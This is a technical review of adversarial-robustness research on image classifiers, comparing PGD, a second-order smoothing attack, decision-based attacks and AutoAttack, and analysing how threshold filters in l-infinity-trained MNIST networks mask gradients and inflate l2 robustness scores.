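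A paper at the same conference explains why this average is a poor way to attack a defence that adds noise. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, compare two objectives. Let F(x) be the probability that the network gives the correct class. An attack on the noisy classifier should maximise

−ln E[ F(x + d) ]

while the averaged gradient of the S-O attack maximises

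E[ −ln F(x + d) ]

The two objectives differ only in whether the logarithm comes before or after the average, but this changes which copies influence the attack. Suppose there are two noisy copies, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.01 on the other. The gradient of the first objective weights changes in the two probabilities equally. The gradient of the second divides each change by the probability itself, so the copy at 0.01 counts 90 times as much. The attack therefore neglects the copy that the network still classifies correctly and concentrates on the one it already misclassifies, where further progress can lower the average probability by at most 0.005.

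Salman and colleagues' strongest attacks used the first objective, and they report that Cohen and colleagues found attacks on the second ineffective. By this argument, Li and colleagues tested their noise defence with an unsuitable attack, and the defence's measured accuracy may be too high. Its guaranteed accuracy does not depend on any attack, so it is unaffected.

The objection does not directly apply to the S-O attack on adversarially trained networks, which classify the image without added noise. Salman and colleagues describe the second objective as a search for adversarial examples that still fool the original network after Gaussian noise is added. Most such examples also fool the network without the noise, so the search is legitimate but stricter than necessary. If an adversarial region is much narrower than the noise, smoothing can hide it, and the S-O attack may miss examples that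 ordinary PGD would find.

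## Four defences compared under both attacks and both norms, 2019

Li and colleagues used the S-O attack to test whether adversarial training is norm-agnostic, meaning that the trained network withstands attacks limited in several norms. They consider this a minimum requirement for resisting unrestricted attacks, in which the attacker may change an image in any way that preserves its meaning. Mądry and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had reported that l-infinity training also protects against l2 attacks, but the 2019 experiment contradicts this for MNIST.

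The network followed a design by Mądry and colleagues, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, each followed by max-pooling, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The perturbation budgets were 4.0 in l2 and 0.3 in l-infinity. Li and colleagues trained each of the four defences separately on l2 examples, l-infinity examples, and a mixture that alternated between the two. They then attacked the 12 resulting networks with PGD and the S-O attack in both norms. The table gives accuracy in percent.

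| Defence | Training examples | Clean | PGD, l2 | S-O, l2 | PGD, l-infinity | S-O, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | l2 | 98.2 | 97.0 | 96.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Madry | l-infinity | 98.8 | 92.8 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 91.3 |
| Madry | mixed | 98.7 | 73.2 | 18.3 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| TRADES | l2 | 99.4 | 91.7 | 81.7 | 19.7 | 16.9 |
| TRADES | l-infinity | 99.5 | 91.7 | 3.2 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| TRADES | mixed | 99.4 | 90.4 | 84.2 | 15.3 | 14.5 |
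| Ensemble | l2 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ensemble | l-infinity | 99.0 | 65.3 | 65.8 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| Ensemble | mixed | 98.7 | 58.2 | 58.4 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| ATDA | l2 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ATDA | l-infinity | 98.8 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| ATDA | mixed | 99.0 | 57.9 | 56.8 | 81.3 | 83.4 |

### Where the two attacks disagree

The table allows 24 comparisons between PGD and the S-O attack on the same network and in the same norm. The S-O attack was stronger by more than five percentage points in only five of them, all in l2:

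- Madry, trained on l-infinity: 92.8% under PGD, 0.0% under S-O
- TRADES, trained on l-infinity: 91.7% and 3.2%
- Madry, mixed training: 73.2% and 18.3%
- TRADES, trained on l2: 91.7% and 81.7%
- TRADES, mixed training: 90.4% and 84.2%

In the other 19 comparisons, the two attacks differed by less than three points, and PGD was slightly stronger in six of them. The l-infinity-trained ensemble and ATDA networks, for example, scored almost the same under both l2 attacks. When the attack used the same norm as the training, the S-O attack gained at most 1.6 points over PGD, except on TRADES in l2, where it gained 10.

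The first two results in the list show most clearly that a defence can score above 90% against one attack and near zero against another. The l-infinity-trained Madry network classified 98.8% of the clean images correctly. PGD found l2 adversarial examples for about 6% of the test images, while the S-O attack found them for practically all the images the network had classified correctly. Accuracy under PGD was therefore 92.8% because PGD missed adversarial examples that existed, not because the network was robust. TRADES accuracy fell in the same way, so a single bad training run is unlikely to be the cause.

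Li and colleagues attribute the difference to second-order information, but the experiment does not establish why PGD failed. They did not report PGD with many restarts or with as many gradient computations as the S-O attack, and they did not run the S-O attack with its noise set to zero, which would have turned it into ordinary normalised PGD and isolated the effect of the noise.

First-order attacks can find many of the same examples. In 2018, Rony and colleagues attacked the l-infinity-trained MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had published. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, an older method called DeepFool, and their own attack, DDN. DDN takes normalised gradient steps, enlarging the total change while the network still classifies the image correctly and shrinking it once the network misclassifies the image. When they took the smallest successful change from the three attacks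 for each image, the median l2 change was 1.83. The network thus misclassified more than half of the images within half the budget that Li and colleagues later used for PGD.

### Training on l2 and attacking in l-infinity

All four l2-trained networks failed under ordinary l-infinity PGD. TRADES kept 19.7% accuracy and the others 0.4% or less, so a second-order attack had almost no accuracy left to remove.

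This failure occurs because the corners of the l-infinity cube are more than twice as far from the image as the l2 budget used in training allows. Even a network that was perfectly robust within that budget could fail at those corners.

A smaller l-infinity budget would have made the test more informative. With a budget of 0.14, every permitted change has an l2 length of at most 3.92, which is within the l2 budget of 4.0, so a network that was robust in l2 would also have to withstand this attack. Failure at 0.14 would have disproved the l2 claim, whereas failure at 0.3 does not.

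*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), a larger study from the same spring, criticised earlier comparisons for using only one budget per attack and low-resolution images. The MNIST experiment has both limitations. The larger study also found that l2 training may be better than the more common l-infinity training. In the MNIST table, l2 training looks much worse, but a different pair of budgets could change that.

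### The lowest score for each network

An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the lowest score in each row matters more than the average. The next table compares the lowest score under the two PGD attacks with the lowest under all four, in percent.

| Training examples | Attacks counted | Madry | TRADES | Ensemble | ATDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | PGD only | 0.4 | 19.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
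| l2 | all four | 0.0 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity | PGD only | 92.5 | 91.7 | 65.3 | 62.6 |
| l-infinity | all four | 0.0 | 3.2 | 65.3 | 61.3 |
| mixed | PGD only | 73.2 | 15.3 | 58.2 | 57.9 |
| mixed | all four | 18.3 | 14.5 | 58.2 | 56.8 |

For l-infinity training, adding the S-O attack changes every defence's rank. Under PGD alone, Madry comes first, followed by TRADES, ensemble training and ATDA. Under all four attacks, ensemble training comes first, followed by ATDA, TRADES and Madry. Testing only with PGD, even in both norms, would therefore favour Madry, the only one of the four networks that the S-O attack defeated on every image.

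The lowest score is an upper bound on the share of images that survive all four attacks, because different attacks can fool different images. For the l-infinity-trained ensemble network, that share is 65.3% if the strongest attack fooled every image that the others did. It is 13.2% if the attacks fooled entirely different images, apart from the 1% that the network misclassified without any attack. For ATDA, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 61.3%. Li and colleagues don't report whether each image survived all four attacks, which would have given the exact share.

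### Mixed training

Alternating between l2 and l-infinity examples, rather than training only on l-infinity examples, raised the lowest score of Madry training from 0.0% to 18.3% and that of TRADES from 3.2% to 14.5%, but lowered the scores of ensemble training and ATDA by several points. Li and colleagues conclude that mixing the examples "barely helps".

Some results from the mixed networks are odd enough to make that conclusion unsafe. The mixed TRADES network scored 15.3% under l-infinity PGD, less than the TRADES network trained only on l2 examples (19.7%), while the other three mixed networks all scored above 81%. ATDA's accuracy under l-infinity PGD rose from 62.6% to 81.3% when l2 examples replaced part of its l-infinity training. Adding l2 examples also lowered the ensemble and ATDA networks' accuracy under l2 PGD by 7.1 and 5.7 points, although training on l2 examples alone gave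 about 99%.

The paper doesn't explain these results. It gives one result per network, with no repeated runs, and omits the weight of the TRADES penalty and the number of attack steps. A failed run or a poorly chosen setting could account for any of the results. Even small differences in training can change accuracy substantially. Vivek and Babu trained three CIFAR-10 ensemble networks that differed only in their frozen source networks, and their accuracy under PGD ranged from 0.85% to 7.11%. Ensemble training's four-point lead over ATDA is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method.

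Some loss from covering both norms may be unavoidable. In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical setting, there must be a trade-off between robustness to different kinds of perturbation, and they found similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also proposed new ways of training on several kinds of perturbation at once, so the poor results of simple alternation don't show how well a more careful mixture would do.

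### Is an l2 budget of 4.0 too large?

A change of this size can alter the digit itself. For example, adding ten white pixels, which have an l2 length of only 3.2, might close the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 and turn it into a 9. If a classifier then labels the image "9", that is not a meaningful error.

Li and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the S-O attack with an l2 budget of 2.0, which reduced accuracy to 41.04%. They don't say which network this figure is for, but their sample images at this budget come from an attack on TRADES. The network classifies an altered 2 as a 0 and an altered 3 as an 8. The researchers concede that the changes are noticeable but argue that they don't alter the digits' meaning.

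The figure is close to the first-order results of Rony and colleagues, whose attacks left the published Madry network with 38.6% accuracy at the same budget. An undefended network kept 9.2%. Training on l-infinity examples therefore gave some l2 protection at 2.0, though far less than l2 PGD had suggested. Li and colleagues had claimed in the 2018 preprint that their attack made the l-infinity-trained Madry network less accurate than an undefended one, but the measurements at 2.0 don't support this as a general statement.

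The large budget also casts doubt on the highest l2 scores. The l2-trained Madry, ensemble and ATDA networks had accuracies between 96.6% and 99.0% under both l2 attacks at a budget of 4.0. Rony and colleagues trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples with l2 perturbations of up to 2.4, and its accuracy was only 74.8% at 2.0. For half of the test images, a perturbation of about 2.55 or less was enough to fool the network, and some of the adversarial images had actually changed class, including a 0 that became a 6.

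Training with a larger budget might explain part of the difference, but no training can make a classifier robust on both of two images that have different labels and are less than 8.0 apart. The image halfway between them is within 4.0 of both, and the classifier can give it only one label. A true robust accuracy of 99.0% would mean that removing 1% of the test images eliminates every such pair. An l2 distance of 8.0 corresponds to 64 fully flipped pixels, and a 4 and a 9 can easily be closer than that, so both attacks very probably missed many adversarial examples on these networks.

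The experiment included no decision-based or transferred attacks, which don't rely on the attacked network's own gradients and so could have tested this. Transferred attacks would have needed little extra compute, since 12 networks were already trained. Li and colleagues did use them in their NeurIPS paper of the same year, and found that images made on a Madry-trained network gave the strongest black-box attacks on both TRADES and their own defence.

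### Which attack did the ensemble and ATDA networks train on?

Ensemble training and ATDA originally used one-step attacks, and Li and colleagues describe both as one-step methods in their review of earlier work. They don't state which attack they used to train their own versions.

The score of 90.2% under l-infinity PGD seems too high for one-step training. With the same layer sizes and budget, Vivek and Babu's FGSM-trained ensemble networks scored at most 0.34%, and only their PGD-trained network came close to 90.2%.

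A badly configured PGD test probably doesn't explain the difference. The S-O attack, which normalises its gradient, also left Li and colleagues' ensemble network with 88.9% accuracy. An iterated FGSM attack without a random start was weaker than PGD, but it still reduced the accuracy of Vivek and Babu's ensemble networks to 5.39% or less.

Their l2 results support the same conclusion. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the three FGSM-trained ensemble networks on essentially every image, with an average l2 change of at most 1.88. At most 47% of the images could have needed a change of 4.0 or more, because a larger share would have raised the average above 1.88. The ensemble network in the 2019 table kept about 65% accuracy under l2 changes of up to 4.0.

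In the original tests by Song and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST, one-step ATDA was far more robust to l-infinity PGD than one-step ensemble training, at 68.6% against 4.3%. In the 2019 table the order is reversed, with 62.6% for ATDA and 90.2% for ensemble training. Song and colleagues did not test ATDA on MNIST, with either one-step or PGD training, so there is no original result to compare.

The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues trained at least their ensemble networks on multi-step examples, some of them generated on the network being trained. Vivek and Babu found that an MNIST network became robust without extra terms in the loss only when the number of multi-step examples reached about 40% of the batch size. If this explanation is right, the ensemble rows describe a kind of PGD training with additional source networks, and they provide no evidence that the original method,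 which takes much less computation, resists white-box attacks in either norm.

### Does ensemble training avoid the degenerate minimum?

Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble training to prevent the degenerate minimum of one-step training. Because it also helped against the S-O attack, Li and colleagues infer that Madry training and TRADES have the same problem. PGD and the S-O attack perform alike on the ensemble network, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the S-O attack's advantage on other networks comes from the degenerate minimum. They recommend ensemble training as a standard part of adversarial training.

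The definition of a degenerate minimum doesn't fit the paper's main example, because it concerns only the region that training is meant to protect. For the l-infinity-trained Madry network, that region is the l-infinity cube, where accuracy was 92.5% under PGD and 91.3% under the S-O attack. The ensemble network had almost the same gap, with 90.2% and 88.9%. Neither result suggests a degenerate minimum, so ensemble training had none to remove. Accuracy collapsed in the l2 region, part of which lies outside the cube and was not used in training. This is a case of gradient masking under l2 PGD, which can have other causes, such as the threshold filters that Mądry and colleagues identified in their network.

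The mixed Madry network is a better example, although Li and colleagues don't use it. Its training included l2 examples, yet its accuracy was 73.2% under l2 PGD and only 18.3% under the S-O attack. If those l2 training examples came from PGD, as the method implies, the training attack was finding weak examples where much stronger ones existed. The l2-trained TRADES network is a milder case, with a ten-point gap between the two attacks. These results suggest that multi-step training can end in something like a degenerate minimum, but they come from two networks with one run each.

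PGD and the S-O attack may have agreed on the ensemble network because its gradients had become useful, so that PGD could find the same adversarial examples as the S-O attack. This would fit the drop in accuracy under l2 PGD from 92.8% for Madry to 65.3% for ensemble training, and the earlier finding by Tramèr and colleagues that their method restored useful gradients. Alternatively, both attacks may have missed the same examples. The S-O attack is PGD on a smoothed loss, so the two are closely related, and they also agreed on an implausible 99% accuracy for the l2-trained ensemble network.

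Li and colleagues plot gradient lengths as evidence of a flat loss, but only for an ordinary network and a TRADES network. If ensemble training works by preventing flatness, an ensemble network should have longer gradients than a TRADES network, but the plot doesn't include one.

Earlier measurements by Song and colleagues make it doubtful that flatness alone gives the S-O attack its advantage, although they come from a different dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, the average gradient length on clean images was 5.84 for an ordinary network, 5.52 after FGSM training, 3.24 after ensemble training and 0.49 after ATDA. The FGSM-trained network had a clear degenerate minimum but was hardly flatter than the ordinary one. ATDA had the flattest loss, but its networks show almost no difference between PGD and the S-O attack in the 2019 table.

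### The missing effect on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues say in a short note that they did not observe similar results on CIFAR-10, but give no figures. In the 2018 preprint, they attacked a Madry-trained CIFAR-10 network with an l2 budget of 0.39, and the S-O attack lowered its accuracy from 69% to 63%. This is a useful improvement for an attack, but much smaller than the fall from 92.8% to 0.0% on MNIST.

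Li and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images have too many dimensions for adversarial training to reach even a degenerate minimum. They did not test this, and earlier results from Mądry and colleagues contradict it. FGSM training led their CIFAR-10 network to a degenerate minimum as clear as any on MNIST, and their wide PGD-trained network reached a very low loss on attacked training images.

The null result is easier to explain if PGD's failure is specific to MNIST. MNIST's nearly binary pixels allow a defence against l-infinity attacks that has no equivalent in colour photographs, and that defence can interfere with the gradients an l2 attack uses.

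## Why PGD overrated the MNIST networks

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues attacked their l-infinity-trained MNIST network with l2 PGD and reported "significant resistance", with quite good accuracy even when perturbations could reach an l2 norm of 4.5. They printed some of the successful attacks, with l2 norms up to 4, in which the network classified a 9 as a 4 and an 8 as a 3, and noted that perturbations of this size could confuse a person too. This should have cast doubt on the reported accuracy, because an attack that fails on most images when allowed perturbations large enough to change the digit has probably searched badly.

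### The correction, 2017 to 2019

The first sign that PGD had overrated the network came from sparse attacks, which change a few pixels a lot. Mądry and colleagues had invited others to attack their network, but only with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. Their attack, EAD, searches for a misclassified image while penalising both the squared l2 length of the change and its l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The l1 penalty favours changing few pixels. Without it, EAD becomes the Carlini-Wagner attack.

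EAD and Carlini-Wagner examples were made on three ordinarily trained networks and transferred to the Madry network. When the wrong class had to win by a moderate margin on the source networks, EAD examples fooled the Madry network on 94.5% of 1,000 images, with an average l2 change of 4.2. Carlini-Wagner examples fooled it on 71.3%, with an average of 3.7. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, the best EAD setting succeeded 98.5% of the time and the best Carlini-Wagner setting 92.9%, and EAD's l2 change was slightly smaller. These results didn't refute the l-infinity claim, because the examples typically changed at least one pixel by almost the full range from black to white.

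*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) then tested the published network with attacks that use no gradients. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only steps that leave the label wrong. The paper's own Pointwise Attack turns random pixels black or white until the label changes, then resets them one by one, keeping only resets that leave the label wrong. The table gives accuracy at an l2 budget of 1.5.

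| Attack | Ordinary network | Madry network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13% | 88% |
| DeepFool | 18% | 91% |
| Transferred examples | 14% | 94% |
| Pointwise Attack | 91% | 71% |
| Boundary Attack | 21% | 37% |
| Strongest l2 attack on each image | 8% | 35% |

PGD beat the Boundary Attack on the ordinary network, as expected, since it uses more information. But the Boundary Attack did much better on the Madry network, where it needed a median change of 1.4, compared with 4.8 for PGD.

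The Pointwise Attack looks mediocre in this table because it minimises the number of changed pixels, not the l2 length of the change. It needed to change a median of four pixels to fool the Madry network and nine to fool the ordinary one. When it was allowed to change 12 pixels, the Madry network's accuracy was 0%. Changing 12 pixels can move an image by at most √12 ≈ 3.5 in l2, which is within the budget of 4.0 that Li and colleagues used. An attack that uses neither gradients nor curvature therefore achieved the same result as their S-O attack, which reduced the accuracy of their own Madry-trained network to 0.0%.

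Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, measured how much extra effort helps PGD. Their attack uses the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, so they can solve directly for the smallest adversarial change inside any one region. The attack starts in the region around a misclassified point, finds the smallest change there, then samples a nearby region and keeps any improvement. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 test images for one of the published Madry networks.

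| l2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini-Wagner | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 88.8 | 73.6 |
| 1.5 | 88.6 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 25.8 |
| 2.0 | 81.2 | 53.6 | 64.4 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 75.8 | 24.8 | 53.8 | 0.4 |
| 3.0 | 65.8 | 6.4 | 46.8 | 0.0 |

Even with ten thousand restarts, far more than is practical for most evaluations, PGD overestimated accuracy by 50 points at a budget of 2.0. On a network trained with l2 PGD, the same four attacks agreed to within four points at that budget. The overestimate comes from combining l-infinity training with an l2 attack.

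In a 2019 revision of their paper, Mądry and colleagues added a decision-based attack and withdrew the claim. They wrote that PGD "significantly overestimates the robustness of the model" in l2, and that the model is unlikely to be robust at 4.5. They still maintained that it withstands l2 attacks better than an ordinary network. Tests by Croce and colleagues support this at small budgets. At 1.0, the strongest attack left the Mądry network with 73.6% accuracy and an ordinary network with 47.2%. At 2.0 the figures were 3.2% and 0.2%, so the advantage had almost disappeared.

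### Three filters out of 32

Mądry and colleagues suggest that the network's first layer misleads PGD. This layer has 32 filters, each of which normally combines a small patch of pixels. In the l-infinity-trained networks, only three filters did any work, and each had a single nonzero weight, so it merely rescaled one pixel at a time. With the ReLU unit that follows, such a filter computes

ReLU(αx − β)

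where x is the pixel value and α and β are constants. The output is zero until the pixel passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reports that one of the published networks had two filters with a threshold of 0.3 and one with a threshold of 0.7. The table shows the calculated output of each filter.

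| Pixel value | ReLU(0.6(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(1.34(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(0.86(x − 0.7)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 1 (white) | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

Against an l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3, these filters protect the network much as rounding every pixel would. Black pixels never activate them, and ink pixels still activate the two with the lower threshold. Because no filter switches on or off, the loss is smooth and PGD can search it effectively. Results from other attacks confirm that PGD works well here. PGD cut the accuracy of the network that Tramèr and Boneh trained to 91.1%, while a decision-based l-infinity attack left it at 98.5%.

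The networks learned these filters on their own during training. When Mądry and colleagues tried to build the same features into a network by hand and skip adversarial training, simple PGD fooled it on every test image. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), however, reports that at a smaller l-infinity budget of 0.1, adding a thresholding layer was enough to give nearly state-of-the-art robustness.

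The l2 budget of 4.0 lets an attacker turn 16 black pixels white. Each change raises the outputs of the three filters from zero to 0.42, 0.94 and 0.26, which greatly alters everything the later layers receive. But the derivative of all three filters is zero at a black pixel, so they add nothing to the gradient that would help the attacker choose which 16 of an MNIST image's roughly 630 black pixels to change.

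The remaining gradient at those pixels comes from the other 29 filters, whose weights are tiny. PGD still takes full-sized steps, but if that gradient spreads the perturbation budget evenly, each pixel changes by only 0.14, less than half of what it takes to reach the threshold. The thresholding filters are active at ink pixels, so PGD can use the gradient there to erase parts of a stroke, but not to find where to add one.

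Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around a test image in two directions, one taken by PGD and the other by a gradient-free attack. The loss was flat and then rose suddenly, like a step, and the gradient-free attack's successful direction was at right angles to PGD's. At an l2 budget of 2, their l-infinity-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy against PGD but 14.0% against the Boundary Attack. Against PGD, it even scored higher than a network trained on l2 examples, which kept 74.7%.

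The successful attacks all avoid searching upwards from the flat part. The Boundary Attack and the linear-region attack start from misclassified images, where enough pixels are already past the threshold, and work back towards the original. The Pointwise Attack makes pixels fully black or white, which takes them past the threshold in one step.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* also found a strong correlation between threshold filters and weakness against decision-based attacks, across MNIST networks trained in several ways. The weakness is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of the published networks. The correlation doesn't prove that the filters cause it, though, and Mądry and colleagues say only that they are "potentially" the cause.

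### How noise could expose the gradients

The S-O attack also starts at the clean image and follows gradients, but it broke the l-infinity-trained Madry network where PGD had failed. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss being flat and to the curvature that remains when the gradient vanishes. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients can't explain why first-order attacks work so well on the same network in l-infinity.

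The threshold filters suggest a different explanation, which needs no curvature at all. The S-O attack computes its gradients at noisy copies of the image, and the noise pushes some black pixels over the threshold. For a filter with slope α and threshold t, the average slope over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is

α · Φ((x − t) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. For a black pixel and a threshold of 0.3 this gives the following.

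| σ | Share of black pixels over 0.3 | Number out of 630 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | practically none | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.13% | about 1 |
| 0.2 | 6.7% | about 42 |
| 0.3 | 16% | about 100 |

With σ = 0.3, the averaged gradient at every black pixel contains 16% of the slope that PGD misses. With σ = 0.1 it contains only 0.13%, but even that may be enough. The attack averages over many noisy copies at each step and normalises the result, so a few pixels that noise carries over the threshold can dominate if the rest of the gradient is weak. The chance of crossing the threshold also grows as the attack brightens a pixel. With σ = 0.1, it rises from 0.13% for a black pixel to 6.7% for a pixel at 0.15.

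An attack that used the exact Hessian at the clean image would get no more information from these filters than PGD does. Each filter is flat at a black pixel, so its second and all higher derivatives are zero there.

This explanation is an inference from the filters and the attack's formula. Li and colleagues did not measure which filters their noise activated, and they give no value for σ. The restarts used by Croce and colleagues offer some indirect support, since a random starting point is also noise. At an l2 budget of 3.0, a random start changes each pixel by about 0.11 (root mean square) and lifts between one and two black pixels over the threshold. At 2.0, only about one start in 120 lifts any. Restarts reduced accuracy much more at 3.0 (from 65.8% to 6.4%) than at 2.0 (from 81.2% to 53.6%). But they also reduced it by 14 percentage points at 1.5, where even 10,000 starts would hardly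 ever lift a single pixel, so they must also help in some other way.

Two other results fit less well. Schott and colleagues ran PGD with slopes estimated from differences in the loss between nearby images. A difference taken across the threshold ought to reveal the hidden slope. The median change did fall from 4.8 to 3.4, but accuracy at a budget of 1.5 stayed at 88%. They tried several step sizes, but the result is weak evidence unless some of them exceeded 0.3. The ensemble network in the 2019 comparison is harder to explain. It withstood l-infinity attacks about as well as the Madry network, but the S-O attack gained nothing over PGD in l2. Noise should have helped the S-O attack if the ensemble network had the same filters as the Madry network, so it may have resisted l-infinity attacks in another way. Inspecting its first layer would show whether it had those filters.

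One experiment could distinguish the threshold account from the flat-loss account. It would run two noise-free l2 attacks on an l-infinity-trained Madry network, both starting from the clean image, with the same number of steps and high numerical precision. The first attack would move along the leading eigenvector of the exact Hessian. The second would be ordinary PGD, except that it would compute the gradient as if the three threshold filters were always active, without changing the network's predictions. If PGD fails because it lacks curvature information, the eigenvector attack should succeed. If it fails because of the thresholds, the altered PGD should succeed and the eigenvector attack should do no better than plain PGD.

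### Why CIFAR-10 networks behave differently

A threshold works on MNIST because hardly any pixel lies near it. In CIFAR-10 photographs, the colour values fill the whole range, so many lie within 8/255 of any threshold a filter uses, and a small change can switch the filter on or off. The network would also lose the detail below the threshold, which in a photograph is often part of the object. For both reasons, learning such filters would help the network little.

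The l2 budgets are also smaller on CIFAR-10. An MNIST budget of 2.0 lets an attack flip four pixels completely, but the usual CIFAR-10 budget of about 0.5 is too small to change even one of an image's 3,072 colour values from 0 to 1.

Gradient attacks work about as they should on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh attacked l-infinity-trained networks on both datasets with perturbations bounded in the l1 norm. On MNIST, their l1 version of PGD left 66.9% accuracy, while the gradient-free Pointwise Attack left 15.0%. On CIFAR-10 the gradient attack was stronger, as is normal, leaving 19.4% accuracy compared with 52.7% for the Pointwise Attack.

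In the l2 tests by Croce and colleagues, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows gradients, was at most 1.8 points behind the best attack on CIFAR-10 but up to 61 points behind on MNIST. PGD with one start was up to 22.8 points behind on CIFAR-10, so a single PGD run isn't a safe test even there. But Carlini-Wagner, also a first-order attack, nearly closed that gap.

Some of the l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 is also real. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* combined several gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on each image. At an l2 budget of 0.5, an l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 57.3% accuracy, close to the 61.6% of an l2-trained one. On MNIST, at a budget of 2.0, the l-infinity-trained network kept 13.6% and the l2-trained one 69.2%. Li and colleagues found only a small advantage for the S-O attack on CIFAR-10, probably because PGD had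 missed few adversarial examples there.

Gradient masking can still occur on CIFAR-10 for other reasons, as it did after FGSM training.

### Diagnosing a split score

A network that scores high under one attack and near zero under another may have any of three problems, and sometimes more than one.

A network may not be robust in the norm that the stronger attack uses. In the 2019 comparison, for example, ordinary l-infinity PGD defeated the l2-trained networks, so PGD's search for adversarial examples had not failed.

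The l-infinity-trained MNIST networks are not robust to l2 perturbations of size 2.0 and above. PGD fails to reveal this because the networks' gradients are masked.

Or the network may be fitted to its training attack, so that it withstands that attack in the norm and budget used for training but fails against a slightly different one. FGSM training is the standard example, but this can also happen with PGD. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) describes an MNIST network trained at an l-infinity budget of 0.5 that kept 80% accuracy under its training PGD and 30% under another attack. Even 30% is far too high, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image uniformly grey, so true robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common digit, 11.35%. Sharma and Chen obtained exactly that accuracy when they ran standard Madry training at 0.5 and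 the network predicted a single class for every image.

The table gives the result to expect from each test.

| Test | Not robust in that norm | Masked gradients | Fitted to the training attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| More steps, other step sizes, restarts | little change, because PGD already succeeds | accuracy often keeps falling, but may stay too high | a large fall |
| Larger budgets | accuracy soon reaches zero | accuracy stays high where images have lost their meaning | accuracy stays high under the training attack only |
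| Gradient-free attacks | weaker than PGD | stronger than PGD | stronger than the training attack, weaker than a good PGD |
| Examples transferred from other networks | weaker than PGD | sometimes stronger than PGD | often stronger than the training attack |

Schott and colleagues wrote that the Madry network overfits the l-infinity metric. Tramèr and Boneh call this somewhat unfair, since the network does what it was trained to do. The l-infinity tests support Tramèr and Boneh. At a budget of 0.3, the network kept 90% accuracy against PGD and 88% against the strongest l-infinity attack for each image. A network fitted to its training attack would have shown a much larger gap.

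The easiest check is to rerun the same attack with a larger budget. An l2 budget of 0.5 × 28 = 14 is enough to turn any black-and-white MNIST image uniform grey, so if an attack still fails on most images at that budget, the attack is certainly at fault. The failure usually shows at much smaller budgets, as it did at 4.5.

None of these tests can prove that a high score is right. Extra steps don't help where the gradient is zero, and 10,000 restarts missed most of the adversarial examples at 2.0. Transfer also overstated the Madry network's robustness. Schott and colleagues' transferred examples left it with 94% accuracy at 1.5, more than PGD did, although the Boundary Attack cut it to 37%. Decision-based attacks depend on chance as well, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports that restarts make them considerably stronger. Schott and colleagues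 found no attack that was strongest on every network, and the strongest attack often varied from image to image.

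## Evaluation with AutoAttack, 2020 to 2026

Attacks with hand-picked settings had overrated many defences besides the MNIST networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They offered it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest attack possible. By 2025 it had become the standard benchmark, according to Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*

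### Why fixed-step PGD was unreliable

Standard PGD uses the same step size throughout. If the step is too large, the attack jumps back and forth over a peak in the loss, and if it is too small, the attack stays near its starting point. Suppose an image has one pixel, the loss peaks at a change of +0.13, and PGD starts at 0 with a step of 0.1. It moves to 0.1, then alternates between 0.2 and 0.1 for the rest of the run. Halving the step and restarting from 0.1 takes it to 0.15, and halving the step again takes it to 0.125.

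Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on published Madry and TRADES networks, with seven step sizes between 2ε and ε/100. The loss tended to level off below the best value that their own method reached, so a large number of steps does not make an attack strong. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adapts the step size as follows:

1. Start with a step of 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole permitted region. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move.
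2. Check progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since then, unless the last check already halved it.
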